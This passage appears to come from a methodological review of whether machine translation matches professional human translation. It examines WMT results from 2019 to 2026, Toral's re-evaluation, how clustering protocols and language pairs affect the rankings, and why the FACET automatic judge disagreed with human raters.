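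This claim is better supported, because missing context can no longer explain the system's lead. It is also narrower than the phrase "comparable to human professionals" suggests. The Czech result concerns one agency's news translations, and the system won on adequacy but not fluency, so it does not support a general claim of parity. Popov and colleagues later found the same split in English–Russian translation, where two systems scored above the human reference on accuracy but none did on fluency.

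Popel and colleagues also asked people to tell whether a translation came from a human or the system, and most participants struggled. This is limited evidence of parity, because a participant can fail the test despite having a real ability to tell the two apart. For example, someone who judges 100 translations needs at least 61 correct answers for a significant result, so a participant who can identify the origin 60 per cent of the time would fail slightly more often than not. Failing to identify the machine also does not show that its translations are equally good, because human translations contain errors too.

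### The three claims from WMT 2019

All three claims in 2019 involved Facebook's system. It significantly beat the human translation from English to German and tied with it from English to Russian. From German to English, it was one of several systems that tied with the human translation.

The organisers had stopped using translated source texts by then, but Toral identified three remaining problems:

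- Raters saw the sentences of a document in order, but only one at a time. They had to remember earlier sentences and could not look ahead, although a headline may be ambiguous until one has read the article.
- Crowd workers supplied 487,674 of the roughly 730,000 judgments, and fewer than half of these came from workers who had passed the quality control. Researchers supplied the rest. WMT did not use professional translators.
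- From German to English, raters compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the source.

To correct for these problems, Toral had translators and non-translators rank human and machine translations of the first 20 documents in each test set (302 to 317 sentences per set). The non-translators were native speakers of the target language with advanced knowledge of the source language. All raters saw the sentences before and after the current one, had the whole source document in a separate file, and finished each document in one session.

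The next table shows how often each side won; the remaining judgments were ties. German to English had two human translations: REF, which WMT had used as the reference, and HUMAN, which WMT had ranked against the systems.

| Comparison | Raters | Human preferred | Machine preferred | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 translators | 36.9% | 34.9% | 0.6 |
| English–German | 3 non-translators | 36.7% | 42.3% | 0.06 |
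| English–Russian | 4 translators | 42.3% | 34.4% | < 0.01 |
| English–Russian | 2 non-translators | 45.5% | 35.8% | < 0.01 |
| German–English, HUMAN | 2 translators | 46% and 57% | 34% and 35% | < 0.001 |
| German–English, HUMAN | 1 non-translator | 19% | 66% | < 0.001 |
| German–English, REF | 2 translators | 39% and 42% | 40% and 46% | 0.4 |
| German–English, REF | 1 non-translator | 22% | 59% | < 0.001 |

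**English to Russian.** The parity claim fails. Translators and non-translators both significantly preferred the human translation, and five of the six raters clearly leaned towards it. This agrees with the segment-level study by Graham and colleagues, in which all 12 bad failures were in the system's translations. The original source-based ratings had shown a tie, so changing the raters, context and method was enough to reveal a difference.

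**German to English.** This claim fails too. Toral's translators preferred HUMAN to the system, and also to REF in 59 per cent of the choices that were not ties. WMT's raters had therefore judged HUMAN by comparing it with a worse human translation, REF. HUMAN probably also lost points for wording that differed from REF's.

If WMT had used the source text to rank REF against the system, translators would have found no significant difference, and the claim might have survived. The one non-translator ranked the machine first and HUMAN last, whereas the translators preferred HUMAN to both other versions. This person agreed little with the two translators (κ = 0.11 and 0.13, compared with 0.32 between the translators). An evaluation based on this person's rankings would have rated the system super-human, though one rater cannot represent non-translators in general.

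**English to German.** Toral rejected the claim of super-human performance but did not reject parity, because neither group had a significant preference. That is correct under Microsoft's statistical definition of parity. However, the confidence intervals were wide and the sample was only 20 documents, so the result doesn't establish equivalence.

Freitag and colleagues' MQM study of WMT 2020 adds to the doubt about the 2019 finding. The best English–German system had more than twice the penalty of either ordinary human translation. The texts, translators and systems were different, so this does not refute the earlier result. But it would be surprising if machines had matched human translators in 2019 and fallen that far behind a year later. The most likely explanation is that Toral's test was not sensitive enough, and the best verdict is "inconclusive".

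### The winning cluster in 2024 and 2025

By 2024, WMT had fixed many of the faults in its earlier evaluations. It used original source texts, whole paragraphs and professional annotators. Kocmi and colleagues report that the human translation was in the winning cluster, the top group in the ranking, in 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024 and 6 of 15 in 2025.

Finding the human translation in the winning cluster does not establish parity, because it may be there alone. Popov and colleagues note, for example, that WMT's ratings of the full test set for English–Russian in 2024 put the human translation alone in the top cluster. Counting all seven pairs as cases of parity would therefore wrongly include English–Russian.

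Missing the winning cluster is more informative, because it means that every entrant in that cluster scored significantly higher than the human translation. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in all but at most two language pairs, 14 in total. The human translation missed the winning cluster in nine pairs, so Gemini scored significantly higher than it in at least seven. Chance might produce one or two such results across 15 pairs, but not seven.

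The drop from 7 of 11 to 6 of 15 is weak evidence that systems overtook human translators during that year. If human translations had the same chance of reaching the winning cluster in both years, a gap at least this large would occur about four times in ten. Also, only eight language pairs appeared in both years, and the organisers selected harder texts in 2025.

**The human translation may be poor.** In 2024 the organisers checked the quality of the human translations with GEMBA-MQM, a program that has GPT-4 list the errors in a text. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error subtracts one point. The Hindi translation averaged −3.33, against −2.03 for Czech and −1.38 for Spanish. Russian also scored badly. The agency that supplied the Russian translation improved it after seeing the scores, while the Hindi agency insisted that its work was flawless. Human raters later put the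 Hindi translation in the third cluster and the Russian one in the first.

In Hindi, therefore, the systems beat a translation that the organisers already considered substandard. But the GEMBA check is not reliable enough to rule out a poor translation, because the Ukrainian translation also missed the winning cluster even though its score had not indicated a problem.

**The protocol may have changed the result.** ESA produced 37 per cent more clusters in 2024 than the previous method, with half as many ratings. A method that sorts entrants into more clusters can move a human translation out of the winning cluster, or leave it there alone, without any change in quality. The result also depends on the sample. On the 497 English–Russian segments that Popov and colleagues re-examined, WMT's own ratings no longer separated the human translation from the best systems, and two of those systems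 had higher average ratings than the human translation. The cESA trial on English–Japanese texts showed that the number of translations on the screen can also change the human translation's rank.

Kocmi and colleagues instead suggested that the 2024 results show ESA works well, because the human translation reached the winning cluster in most language pairs and they knew of a fault in one of the others. This reasoning is risky in a parity test because it treats a high rank for the human translation as a sign of a good method. A method that correctly ranked machine translations above the human one would look faulty.

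**The systems may really be better.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best system in 9 of 11 language pairs in 2024, and Gemini's record in 2025 was even stronger. Gemini's wins are more impressive because the selection of difficult texts should have slightly favoured the human translators. But difficult texts also made good human translations harder to get, and WMT normally ranked only one human translation per language pair.

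The comparison is also uneven because Gemini is a single system, while the "human" entry comes from different translators and agencies in each language. Six human translations reached the winning cluster under the same conditions, so the other nine results may partly reflect differences between agencies. To test this, the organisers would need a second, independently commissioned translation for each of the nine pairs. If Gemini beat both translations, a weak translator would be a much less likely explanation.

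In 2025, a leading system beat one professional translation in at least seven language pairs, under a fairly sound protocol. This is the strongest result for machines in the WMT series, but it doesn't show that the system would beat professional translators in general. The 2024 results support a win over one professional translation in fewer pairs, and Hindi is not among them.

### Human translations at WMT 2026

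In 2026, WMT raters saw several translations together. Some human entries were translated from scratch, and others were post-edited machine output. Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the averages for 16 language pairs from the published ratings. These pairs had 44 entrants, including human translations in six pairs.

Kanojia and colleagues ranked the translations in two ways, by averaging scores over all segments and by averaging within each document first. Translations made from scratch came first in both rankings. Post-edited translations came eighth in the segment ranking, behind six participating systems, but second in the document ranking.

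The ranking depends on this choice because of the spoken texts. Raters treated each spoken text as one segment, while a software document contributed up to 37. In the team's own entry, speech made up 20 per cent of the segments but 66 per cent of the documents, so averaging by document gives speech far more influence than averaging by segment. The next table compares the scores of the human translations with those of the team's machine-made pseudo-references on the same segments, separately for speech and for everything else.

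| Segments | From scratch | Pseudo-references | Post-edited | Pseudo-references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.7 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 74.7 |
| Without speech | 83.8 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Speech only | 83.4 | 69.2 | 83.4 | 63.9 |

Human translations scored at least as well on speech as on other texts, while the pseudo-references scored much worse on speech. Stronger systems also did worse on this kind of material. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on documents with a video or screenshot and 88.6 on documents with text alone.

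According to WMT, errors in the automatic transcripts may explain part of this difference, as in 2025, because raters judged spoken texts against the original video. Not every system used the video directly. For Cohere's system, Kocmi and colleagues made their own transcripts of the English videos and used the official ones for Chinese and Czech.

### Correcting the 2026 ranking for language pairs

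A more basic problem with the 2026 ranking is that most systems entered many language pairs, while the human translations appeared in only six of the 16. Raters may be stricter in some languages, and some pairs are harder to translate, so an entrant can gain or lose places because of the pairs it appeared in. Kanojia and colleagues call the ranking descriptive because raters scored different systems on different parts of the test set.

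Raters scored the pseudo-references in all 16 language pairs, so both kinds of human translation can be compared with them. The pseudo-references averaged 78.0 on the segments with a translation from scratch and 74.7 on those with a post-edited one. Translations from scratch scored 5.7 points higher than the pseudo-references, and post-edited translations 5.8 points higher. The 3.2-point difference between the two kinds of human translation could therefore come entirely from the language pairs and texts on which raters scored them.

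The same measure allows a rough comparison with the best systems. For each language pair, Kanojia and colleagues give the average lead of six strong systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, over the pseudo-references. The translations from scratch appear to come from English–Icelandic, English–Estonian and Czech–German, and the post-edited ones mostly from English–Japanese, Chinese–Japanese and English–German. Weighting each pair by its number of segments gives these estimates.

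| Human translation | Human lead | Lead of the six systems in those pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 5.7 | about 3.7 | Human about 2 points ahead |
| Post-edited | 5.8 | about 6.8 | Human about 1 point behind |

These estimates are too rough to support a claim of parity or superiority, because the leads come from slightly different sets of segments and the best system for a language pair may be well above the average of the six. But they make it more credible that translations from scratch rank first, since that ranking does not seem to result only from easier language pairs. They also suggest that professionals who corrected machine output came close to the level of the strongest systems.

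### The closest results to equality in 2026

Two comparisons in the 2026 data come close to an equivalence test. On 295 segments of software text, the pseudo-references scored 0.3 points higher than translations from scratch, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.6 to 3.0. On 437 segments of news, they scored 0.3 points higher than post-edited translations, with an interval from −2.0 to 2.6. An evaluator who had declared a margin of 3 points in advance could have claimed equivalence in both cases.

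Nobody had declared such a margin, and Kanojia and colleagues singled out these two comparisons because they were the closest. Their intervals also treat segments as independent. Software documents in this test averaged about 25 segments, so the 295 segments may come from only about 12 documents. If scores within a document correlate at 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the interval extends about 5 points either way instead of 3. For news, with about 12 segments per document, it extends just over 3 points.

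With that correction, neither result shows equivalence within 3 points, but both are good reasons to run a proper test on software and news texts, with more documents and a margin fixed beforehand. The test should also use a single system, because the pseudo-references combine the output of seven models.

### Why an automatic judge disagreed

The automatic judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* produced a very different ranking. Post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 and translations from scratch 13.3, below many of the systems.

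FACET uses one small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, in three passes. One pass checks the translation against the source for errors in meaning. Another checks the translation alone for errors in language, and the last checks whether names and terms stay consistent through the document. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and the sum of the severities determines the segment's score.

The two average ranks also come from different language pairs. FACET ranked translations from scratch in seven pairs and post-edited translations in six, and only Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese had both. But in these two pairs, the post-edited translation ranked first and the one from scratch fifteenth, so the choice of pairs does not explain the gap.

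FACET's developers offered two explanations. The judge might score polished work above a first draft, or it might favour translations that stay close to the source, as post-edited ones do. They left the question to the human evaluation, whose results make the first explanation less likely. FACET ranked the translations made from scratch eighth for Icelandic, ninth for Estonian and fifteenth for Czech–German. In what appear to be the same three language pairs, human raters scored them about 2 points above the average of six strong systems, so the raters evidently did not regard them as unpolished drafts.

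The scoring rule is another possible explanation. Human raters marked more errors per segment in translations from scratch than in post-edited ones (1.22 against 0.81), but fewer major errors (0.30 against 0.36). FACET treats severities 1 and 2 as minor and 3 and 4 as major. If a minor error costs 1.5 points on average and a major one 3.5, the human raters' marks give a penalty of 2.4 per segment for translations from scratch and 1.9 for post-edited ones. The marks come from different texts, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that adding up errors can favour post-editing even when raters' overall scores do not.

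FACET is also unreliable for some of the smaller languages. For English to Ladin, a language of northern Italy, it ranked the human translation fifteenth and GPT OSS 120B first, although that model's average rank across all pairs was 18.4. A judge with little knowledge of a language cannot distinguish a human translator's unfamiliar wording from an error. FACET's ranking should therefore not be used to support a claim that machines have surpassed human translators, and its high rank for post-edited translations is equally weak evidence of the quality of those translations.

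### Fiction

The 2026 ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed covered no novels or short stories, so they cannot support a claim about literary translation. In 2025, WMT's raters found literary texts the easiest for systems to translate, but they were marking errors in one passage at a time. Readers who judge the experience of reading may reach a different conclusion. Readers preferred the human translations in Ferstler and colleagues' 2026 study of literary translation, whereas readers of the TransAgents web novels had slightly preferred the machine's version. A publisher deciding whether a system can replace a literary translator needs a test on the same kind of book, with readers judging long passages and bilingual translators checking the meaning.
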